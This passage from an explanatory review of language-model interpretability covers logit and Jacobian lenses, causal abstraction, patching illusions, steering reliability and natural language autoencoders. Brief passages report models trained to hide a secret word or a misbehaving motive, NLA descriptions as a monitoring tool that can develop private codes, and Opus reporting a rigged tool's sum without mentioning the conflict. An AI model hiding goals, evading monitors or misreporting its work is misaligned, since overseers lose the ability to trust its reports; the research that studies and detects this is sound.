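where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is the model's guess at the next token if it had to stop there. This often works because every layer adds to the same stream, so a direction that favours "Paris" at the end may already favour it some layers earlier. Researchers can also put a feature's decoder direction in place of $\mathbf{h}$, which gives a list of the words that the feature directly promotes. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe earlier "output-centric" work that adds such lists to the evidence from which a language model writes a label.

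Liu and Deng describe features using each SAE unit's encoder and decoder vectors, rather than sample texts or a language model. They compare the encoder vector with the model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network) to find which input tokens tend to activate the unit. They compare the decoder vector with the unembedding matrix to find which output tokens the unit promotes. For example, one feature of Gemma 2 9B promotes "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust", and another promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

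Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top ten words are similar in spelling, lie close together in the model's embedding space, and stand out from the rest of the vocabulary. When they tested output words, which are the words a feature promotes, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. That share depends on the thresholds, which they set at the median of a single layer. The pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers had a coherent list of output words, but more than half did in the last layer. Coherent lists of *input* words were common in the early layers and almost absent after the first third of the network. An early feature may therefore have a clear meaning that can't be found from its output words.

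Some features may have no such list because they act by directing attention. In an attention layer, each token position computes a query and a key, and one position attends more strongly to another when its query matches the other's key. A feature can alter a query or a key without promoting any particular word.

Liu and Deng checked the word lists by ablation. They took 100 semantic features per layer, removed each on the text that activated it most, and measured the change in the logit of its top word. For comparison, they removed a feature of matched size that was active at the same position but had no coherent word list. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the model and layer. This confirms that the later layers don't cancel the predicted effect. It is a fairly easy test to pass, though, because subtracting a vector that points towards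 a word's logit should lower that logit, and the texts were the ones where each feature was strongest.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens gets worse in earlier layers because it ignores everything that later layers do to the stream. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction, the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here, each entry gives the amount by which one number in the final residual stream would change, per unit of change, if somebody nudged one number in the stream at layer $\ell$ very slightly. The lens uses an average of many such tables:

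$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The nudge happens at token position *t*, and its effect appears at the same position or a later one, *t′*. The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over both positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the text used in pretraining. The researchers then apply the model's last step as before:

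$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Averaging over prompts separates the words a direction generally makes more likely from those it promotes only in a particular context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers nudge a direction for France in 100 prompts. In two of them, which ask for a country's capital, the nudge raises the logit of "Paris" by 4. In 50 others it raises the logit of "France" by 1. In the other 48 it affects neither. The direction would seem to mean "Paris" if researchers looked only at a capital-city prompt. But the average effect over all 100 prompts is 0.08 on "Paris" and 0.5 on "France", so the lens ranks "France" higher.

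Including later positions also matters. Neel Nanda, who reviewed the work at Anthropic's request in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), gives the example of a model reading the name "Michael Jordan". The network retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", but "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, so a lens that measured only effects on the next word could easily miss it. Nanda notes that a version of the Jacobian lens restricted to a single output position scored only a little better than the logit lens.

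The average has some odd properties. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that it need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. They work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length one,

$$\|J\mathbf{v}\| = a(\mathbf{v})\,\rho_\tau(\mathbf{v})\,\rho_c(\mathbf{v})$$

where $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect, $\rho_\tau$ measures how steady the effect is across later token positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how similar it is across contexts. Both $\rho$ values lie between 0 and 1. The lens therefore favours directions whose effects are large, steady and consistent. A feature that reverses the meaning of whatever comes next could have a large effect in every context and still nearly disappear, because its effects would cancel out in the average.

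### What the word lists mean and miss

The lens ranks the whole vocabulary, and researchers read the top few words. Those are the words that the activation would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to say now or later. They needn't appear in the prompt or the answer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top words changed over successive layers from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven". In the last few layers, they changed to the rest of "crookedly".

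Researchers tested whether the model uses such words by swapping them. Each word in the vocabulary has its own lens direction (a row of $W_U J_\ell$), so researchers can exchange one word's direction for another's and leave the rest of the activation alone. When Sonnet had picked soccer as its sport but had not yet named it, exchanging "Soccer" for "Rugby" made it report rugby. That result is not very surprising, since the lens is built from effects on what the model says. Swaps in multi-step reasoning are better evidence. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model must get from champagne to France to Paris. Nanda notes that in the middle layers, swapping the intermediate word (here "France") was more effective than swapping the answer. This is hard to explain if the model never used France as a step and the swap worked only because the direction for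 "France" resembles the one for "Paris".

A word's absence from the lens's list is much weaker evidence than its presence. In one experiment, Sonnet read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to continue the passage, Sonnet supplied an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the list. When the researchers instead asked which part of speech came next, "adjective" appeared while Sonnet was reading the same passage. The network can therefore use a property without its name appearing in the list.

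The lens also has directions only for single tokens. Many models split numbers into digits, so the basic lens has no entry for twenty-two in those models, even if they have a direction for it. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer words and phrases. They also found the lists mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the network. Even in the layers where the lens works, a handful of lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of an activation's variance, so the lens labels a small but important part of what the network computes.

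It is still unclear why the lens works and how widely. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses its output as predictions of a few concepts over a short stretch of upcoming text. Nanda reproduced some of the results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but expects some false positives and recommends the lens mainly for suggesting hypotheses. A blog post, *J-Lens*, reports that it did worse than the logit lens at every layer of GPT-2 small. This is weak evidence about larger models, because the post's author, a self-described beginner, built the lens from at most 150 sequences, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

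### Matching a network to a simpler model

A list of promoted words says nothing about how a feature works together with others. Causal abstraction is a formal way to give a part of a network a meaning based on its role in a whole computation. Researchers write down a simple model of how the task might be solved, match its variables to parts of the network, and check that interventions on the two have matching results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

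$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the simple model, and *i* is an intervention on the network. The map $\omega$ translates that intervention into one on the simple model, and $\tau$ translates the network's resulting state. Intervening on the network and translating its resulting state must give the same result as running the simple model under the translated intervention.

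Their example is a task from animal psychology. Given two pairs of objects, the correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. The obvious simple model has two intermediate variables, $B_1$ (the first pair matches) and $B_2$ (the second pair matches), and answers "yes" if they have the same value.

Now take a small network, simplified from theirs, whose four inputs are each 0 or 1. Its first layer computes

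$$u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad u_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad u_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad u_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$$

and its output is $y = |(u_1+u_2)-(u_3+u_4)|$, where 0 means "yes" and 1 means "no". Match $B_1$ to the units $u_1$ and $u_2$ together: the first pair matches exactly when both are 0. Given (1, 1) and (0, 0), all four units are 0 and the network answers "yes". Given (1, 0) and (0, 0), $u_1$ is 1. If we copy $u_1$ and $u_2$ from the second run into the first, *y* becomes 1 and the answer changes to "no". Setting $B_1$ to "mismatched" in the simple model has the same result. If every such swap agrees, we can label the two units "the first pair matches". Neither unit deserves the label alone, since $u_1$ is 0 for the mismatched pair (0, 1) as well as for matched pairs.

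In trained networks the agreement is rarely perfect, so researchers report the percentage of swaps on which network and model agree, called *interchange intervention accuracy*. The model's variables also seldom correspond to individual neurons. When Geiger and others trained a network on this task, they found structure matching the model only after rotating the activation space. Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation by looking for directions that give the desired result when patched.

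Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and others that, if any mapping is allowed, every network that meets some minimal conditions implements every algorithm for its task. We then learn nothing special about a network from finding a match. Restricting the search to rotations and other linear maps helps, but the restriction needs a justification. Geiger and colleagues look for one in the idea that a good match should let us predict how the network will behave on new inputs, which is also a sensible standard for labels. For example, a child who really solves a task by comparing two judgements of sameness should still solve it when arrows replace the faces.

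### The subspace patching illusion

Even a search limited to single directions can give misleading results. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues illustrated this with a network that copies its input. It turns an input *x* into three hidden values, $(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,0,x)$, and outputs $y = 0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3 = x$. Only the third value carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

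Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens only because the direction combines the variation in $h_1$ with the unused influence of $h_2$, but it makes the direction look as though it carries the input to the output. Steering can mislead in a similar way, since increasing $h_2$ changes the output even though $h_2$ never varies in normal use.

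Makelov and colleagues then found what they took to be the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary", partly by tracking which name came first. They searched one MLP layer for a direction carrying this information. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, but patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the rest of the network cannot read, the effect dropped to 13.5%. The same removal only reduced the effect of a direction in the residual stream from 140.7% to 127.5% (an effect over 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average).

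Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this check also rejects good directions. In the copying network, everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the signal. But when the part of the $h_3$ direction that the output weights ignore is removed, patching an input of 1 from 5 along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also noted that the patch in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regarded as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components may contribute to the same task, so one that shifts half of the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

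Wu and colleagues are right that failing the check does not prove a direction illusory. But their objection does not affect the other comparison, in which a direction inside the layer had a large effect while the layer as a whole had none in the expected direction. The layer may contain two representations of name order that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues concede this is possible but think it unlikely to be common. Either way, the patch shows that the direction *can* control the answer, but labelling it "which name came first" also requires evidence that the layer contributes to the answer when nobody intervenes.

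### How reliable is steering?

Ronge and colleagues tried to repeat Templeton and colleagues' steering results on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. They reproduced the basic results. Their coffee feature was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and features for sadness and for making lists also steered the output in line with their labels.

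Other features were less predictable. A feature labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms" changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health made the model name coffee at a strength of 5, but at 6 and 8 the model first named hot tea, and at 8 its grammar began to deteriorate. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect. Labels predicted these effects poorly. Three features in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee" but had different triggers and effects.

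Ronge and colleagues say these are selected examples, so they do not tell us how often steering fails. Some may also be due to chance. A language model's output is partly random, and any small disturbance can change which sport it names, so the switch to soccer may have nothing to do with tennis. Repeating each prompt many times, and steering with unrelated features for comparison, would settle that. The examples do show that one successful demonstration at a well-chosen strength is weak support for a label. Ronge and colleagues conclude that, for safety, reliably predicting what changing a feature will do matters more than saying what the feature represents.

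### The pigeon feature that steers towards robins

Some features' triggers and effects seem to conflict only because the label is bad. One of the features labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it on the prompt "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the", the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". A label that refers to the letters "coff" would fit both the triggers and the effects.

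Another feature presents a real conflict. Its label, written from its triggers, is "references to pigeons and airborne topics", and it was indeed active on "Racing Pigeon". Ronge and colleagues gave the model the prompt "An example for a bird is", which it normally completed with "hummingbird". Steered with the pigeon feature, it answered "American Robin", at strengths of 2, 5 and 10 alike. An interpreter could respond in several ways:

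- *Keep "pigeons".* The triggers fix the meaning, and the robin is a side effect of artificial steering. Ablation could support this, if removing the feature from texts about pigeons made the model worse at predicting what they go on to say about pigeons.
- *Widen the label to "birds".* The explainer may have seen too narrow a sample. In that case the feature should also be active on text about robins and sparrows.
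- *Give it two labels.* The feature might be active on pigeons and promote words for common birds. Liu and Deng's separate treatment of the encoder and decoder vectors makes room for this, and the logit lens or Jacobian lens could show which words the decoder vector promotes.
- *Withhold a label.* The SAE may have merged unrelated directions, or the robin may be what the model says whenever something disturbs it on this prompt. Steering with unrelated features at the same strengths would test the second possibility.

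The steering result counts against the idea that the feature simply promotes the word "pigeon", since stronger steering should then have produced that word. It does little to support the label "birds", because the prompt had already asked for a bird. Until somebody runs the further tests, the most accurate description is that the feature is active on at least some mentions of pigeons, and that on one prompt it steers the model towards robins.

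## Can a language model be trained to describe activations in words?

With the methods described so far, researchers gather evidence about a feature from its triggers or effects, and then someone turns that evidence into a label. A more direct method is to train a language model, called a *verbalizer*, to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words. A verbalizer can produce fluent sentences about any activation, including one from a single moment in a conversation, but it is hard to find out whether those sentences are true.

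### Activation oracles

One way to train a verbalizer is to ask it questions whose answers researchers already know. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, inserted activations from a target model into a second copy of that model, next to a question in ordinary English, and trained the copy to answer. They used about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the target model's instructions, such as what tone it had to adopt;
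- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive;
- requests to predict the words just before or after the activations.

The resulting oracles could also answer some questions unlike those in their training. In one test, the target models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

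The need for known answers limits this approach. Researchers know what tone a model was told to adopt because they can read its instructions, but they have no such record of what it is planning halfway through a sentence. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) describes how oracles can also seem to succeed through "text inversion", in which an oracle infers the words near an activation and answers from those. In the paper's tests, oracles also gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made things up when they had to be specific. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes better training conversations and activations from several layers as partial remedies. But the question itself can also suggest an answer, so an oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian can guess.

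### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that needs no questions or answers: Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Slava Chalnev had independently developed a similar method, the subject of *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, as an SAE does, but the compressed form is a passage of English instead of a set of feature strengths. It has two parts, both made from copies of the target model:

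1. The *verbalizer* (AV) receives a fixed prompt in which an activation $h$ takes the place of one token's embedding. It writes a description $z$, usually four or five short passages.
2. The *reconstructor* (AR) reads the description without seeing $h$, and outputs a vector $\mathrm{AR}(z)$.

Training tries to bring the reconstructed vector close to the original. The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between them:

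$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\right]$$

The average runs over activations from a large corpus and over the descriptions that the verbalizer might write for each one. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation. Suppose always guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5, while the reconstructor's error is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The FVE is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one with the same error as guessing the mean.

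The verbalizer initially writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it hasn't been trained on such input. Training therefore begins with a *warm start*. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet stopped. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the activations. After the warm start, the FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4.

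The main training uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. Descriptions with lower reconstruction error earn a higher reward. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those with the best reconstructions. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from the verbalizer's current descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its warm-start style. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

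### The rhyming couplet

To introduce the method, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a poem, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier research had suggested that Haiku 3.5 considers a rhyme before starting the second line, so they ran the verbalizer on Opus 4.6's activation at the line break, before "rabbit" had appeared.

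The description used the word "rabbit" throughout, in phrases such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit". It correctly presented the text as playful verse, but it also quoted lines that were not in the prompt. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives one of these lines, "Wearing my white jacket", as an example of how the method invents details.

The word "rabbit" alone proves little. The verbalizer is itself a copy of Opus, so it could have picked up the carrot and the rhyme from the activation and worked out the rabbit for itself. The researchers tested whether the description was connected to what Opus did next:

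1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other: $\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edit}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{orig}})$.
3. They steered Opus with this difference at the line break only.

When the added vector was at least half as long as the activation itself, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", which were about equally frequent, in lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, Opus's rhyme did not change. The same replacement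 worked on Haiku 3.5, at the layer where the earlier research had located the planning.

The edited description was full of the word "mouse", so the steering might just have promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation at the end of the formula, and steered with the difference. Odd answers became more common, and steering with a random vector had less effect. The setting was artificial, Opus's behaviour in it was sensitive to small changes, and the setup did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

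Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest a weaker reading of this result. The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so Opus may respond to it as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn an English instruction into an effective steering vector, but it is weaker evidence that the original description accurately described the original activation.

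### Which claims are false?

Researchers call the invented details *confabulations*. To measure them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on ordinary text, had Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each description, and asked it to judge whether the text supported them. They also had it sort the claims by how specific they were. With a passage about Korean history, for example, a claim might concern:

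- a theme (the text is about records of the Joseon dynasty);
- an entity (the text mentions a particular king);
- a detail (the text contains a particular quotation).

According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a blog post from summer 2026, the text supported 64% of the Opus verbalizer's claims about themes, 28% of those about entities and 24% of those about details. The false claims were usually related to the subject. For example, one description named a historical chronicle that would have fitted the passage well but did not appear in it.

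Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more trustworthy. The researchers ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim from the final one. True claims recurred more often. A plausible reason is that a passage's theme affects the activations at many neighbouring positions, while the verbalizer writes each description separately and can invent different details each time. Repetition is not independent confirmation, though, because neighbouring activations have much in common, and a verbalizer with a bias from its warm start could make the same mistake at all of them.

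Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes and checking important findings by another method. In one case, Opus had to solve a sum with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. The researchers checked this by tracing the effects of SAE features on the answer, and found a feature for "ends in 91" that was active while Opus read the question. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that Opus registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

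All these error rates are for claims about the input text. Claims about the model's own thinking, such as that it believed it was being tested, can't be checked this way because there is no transcript of that thinking.

### Does good reconstruction show that a description is true?

The reconstruction loss does nothing to tie words to their ordinary meanings. Imagine that a verbalizer starts writing "cat" wherever it would have written "dog", and "dog" wherever it would have written "cat", while the reconstructor swaps the words back before reading. More generally, let $\sigma$ be any rule that exchanges descriptions one for one. If the new verbalizer writes $\sigma(z)$ instead of $z$, and the new reconstructor AR′ undoes the exchange first, then

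$$\mathrm{AR}'(\sigma(z)) = \mathrm{AR}\left(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))\right) = \mathrm{AR}(z)$$

The reconstructions are unchanged, so the FVE is too, but anyone who reads the descriptions as English will now form false beliefs. Denamganaï (2026) uses this argument in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* to prove that no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn. The warm start and the penalty for drifting from it keep the verbalizer's descriptions in ordinary English. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose.

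A description in ordinary English can also score highly for the wrong reason. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two parts, that the state is active on words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to find the right region of activation space, so the description could score highly even if the second part were false. They compare this with Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and how the expression presents it. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. But if a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, only the first phrase helps to explain why Texas came up.

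Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew that their objective does not require the descriptions to be true, and they offer several kinds of evidence that the descriptions are informative anyway.

They first checked whether the descriptions included information that an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation reveals it. The descriptions improved during training on all five such tests, although the Opus NLA rose only from 83% to 86% on one of them. The researchers acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five. The tests therefore show that the descriptions contain information about the input, but not that they reveal how the network uses it.

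The researchers then checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on the exact wording. The descriptions could still contain false claims, because these changes wouldn't remove them.

They also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, though the pattern was noisy. Šekrst and Geld point out that one would expect this pattern if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's subject matter, since true claims are on average the closest. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, when it should have fallen if the loss strongly favoured true claims.

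The most persuasive evidence comes from findings that researchers could confirm by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found examples where the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. In another test, automated auditors had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while those without one succeeded less than 3% of the time. These results support using descriptions to generate hypotheses, but they do not show that a given sentence is true when nobody can check it independently.

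### What later tests found

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests whether NLAs that reconstruct activations well also describe them truthfully. The experiment compared two NLAs trained on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had a normal warm start. The other's warm start used summaries in which Claude had been told to make every statement false. After training, both reconstructed activations almost equally well, with an FVE of 0.70 for the normal NLA and 0.68 for the other. But a judge model rated 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims as plausible, and only 0.7% of the other's. Reinforcement learning had lowered the normal NLA's rate from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%.

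In the false summaries, Claude usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. When the experimenters trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of the summaries, which describes the last token, it reached an FVE of 0.67, so much of the score may come from a few correct words. These NLAs were far less accurate than Anthropic's, and the exact rates may therefore not carry over to larger models. Still, the result shows that an NLA can reach a high FVE with descriptions that are almost entirely wrong.

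Training removes some flaws from the verbalizer's descriptions. When the experimenters had Claude end every summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the verbalizer dropped the sentence within 100 steps. The sentence took up space and, because it never varied, gave the reconstructor no information. Training puts less pressure on the verbalizer to drop false statements that vary with the input, because these can help the reconstructor.

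In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed single claims in another Qwen verbalizer's descriptions to false alternatives. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected the reconstruction when changed. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound, because the test can miss claims that matter. In a separate experiment on artificial stories and marketplace scenes with known contents, small verbalizers and reconstructors developed private codes in all five standard runs. The reconstructor relied on false wording, much as in the cat-and-dog example, while a separately trained reconstructor mostly failed to use that wording.

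Denamganaï tested what a reader could learn from real descriptions. For each of about 90 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account, then made false versions by changing one or two claims, such as turning a question about trademarks into one about copyright. Another model tried to rank the true account above the false ones, using either the transcript or the NLA's description as evidence. A score of 0% matched a baseline with shuffled evidence, and 100% was a perfect ranking. The model scored 92% to 100% with the transcript, but with the NLA's description it scored only 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. Private codes did not explain these low scores. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, with scores of 58% to 74% for Qwen.

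These line-ups test facts that a reader could find in the transcript. Denamganaï also tested a fact about the model's processing, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the verbalizer's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

Other results are more favourable. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a version trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models they tested. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age or the period of a book. The model was nearly always more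 accurate when it read a few NLA descriptions than when it read the text. The descriptions revealed information that the model could use but did not report when asked directly.

Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded the verbalizer for making true, checkable claims during a short final phase of training, which made its claims about the text substantially more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Two of their other measures, on mathematical methods and the dating of books, improved at first and then declined while reconstruction kept improving. This makes FVE a less reliable way to decide when a verbalizer is good enough.

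### Describing SAE features directly

A verbalizer can also label SAE features. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the Neuronpedia blog, report that NLAs sometimes gave reasonable labels when given a feature's vector instead of an activation. In the reverse test, the reconstructor turned existing labels into vectors, but these were almost never close to the features' own vectors.

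In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to describe features. They added a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B while it processed a fixed prompt, and trained the later layers to generate the feature's label. The training labels came from Neuronpedia, after another language model had filtered out the poor ones. On three sets of features not used in its training, the best version's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's 52%, 81% and 56% of the time. Without this training, the model's labels agreed less than 3% of the time.

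The verbalizer could also combine directions. Given a feature for love and enthusiasm together with one for coffee, it produced "love of coffee". Reversing a direction gave a related meaning rather than its opposite. For example, "lessons learned" became "lesson plan". In a few cases, the verbalizer's label seems better than the original. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the word "forever" always activated it most strongly, and SAEVerbalizer labeled it "forever".

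Meng and colleagues caution that a label can agree with Neuronpedia and still be wrong, since Neuronpedia's labels are guesses based on a feature's triggers, the inputs that activate it. The method also has a mismatch, because it reads a feature's decoder direction but learns from labels that describe its triggers. For a feature like the one that is active on pigeons but steers towards robins, a fluent label from SAEVerbalizer would not establish which bird the feature stands for.

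## Which triggering inputs should count, the typical or the atypical?

Almost every feature has some triggers that don't fit its label. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is also weakly active on other bridges and on San Francisco landmarks. An interpreter can treat such triggers as part of what the feature represents, or set them aside as atypical. But "typical" has at least three meanings, and a trigger can be typical in one sense but not another.

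### Three senses of "typical"

A typical trigger might be:

- one of the *strongest*, meaning those with the highest activation;
- one of the *most frequent* kind, which accounts for most of the occasions when the feature is active;
- an *expected* one, which fits a pattern the interpreter already has in mind, usually the label.

Researchers can't use expected triggers to decide which label is right, because they need a label before they can say what is expected. But expectation also covers cases that the other two senses leave out. If a feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" stays inactive on a sentence about the bridge, that sentence is an exception to the label even though it isn't a trigger.

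The label fits the bridge feature's strong activations better than its typical ones. Templeton and colleagues emphasised the fit with strong activations. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Aizi (2024) pointed out that the median activation in their graph was rated irrelevant to the bridge. Aizi estimated by eye that the label describes the feature well for less than 10% of its activations, and compared naming a feature after its top examples to calling water "the drowning liquid". Another blog post, *quick thoughts on scaling monosemanticity*, similarly concludes from Anthropic's graphs that the labels seem trustworthy only above an activation level of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, which few activations reach.

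### One feature, three labels

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature is active on 1,000 tokens of a corpus:

| Trigger | Times active | Average strength | Share of activations | Share of total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| violins | 50 | 9 | 5% | 29% |
| other musical instruments | 250 | 3 | 25% | 48% |
| restaurants, tickets and other parts of an evening out | 700 | 0.5 | 70% | 23% |

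An interpreter who counts activations will label the feature "evenings out", which covers 70% of them. One who weights activations by strength will choose "musical instruments", which covers 77% of the total strength. One who reads the top twenty examples will see only violins.

All three interpreters have described the data correctly, but they have answered different questions. We can count inputs to learn what we'll probably find when the feature is active, or look at the top examples to learn what activates it most. We could also weight inputs by the square of their activation strength, since an SAE's training penalises the square of the reconstruction error. Leaving out an activation of strength 9 adds roughly 81 to the penalty, while leaving out one of strength 0.5 adds roughly 0.25. With this weighting, violins account for 63% of the total.

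### The dataset illusion

The strongest triggers also depend on which texts the researcher searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied an early language model from Google. They gave BERT about 625,000 sentences from four corpora. BERT's final layer summarized each sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each position in the list as a neuron.

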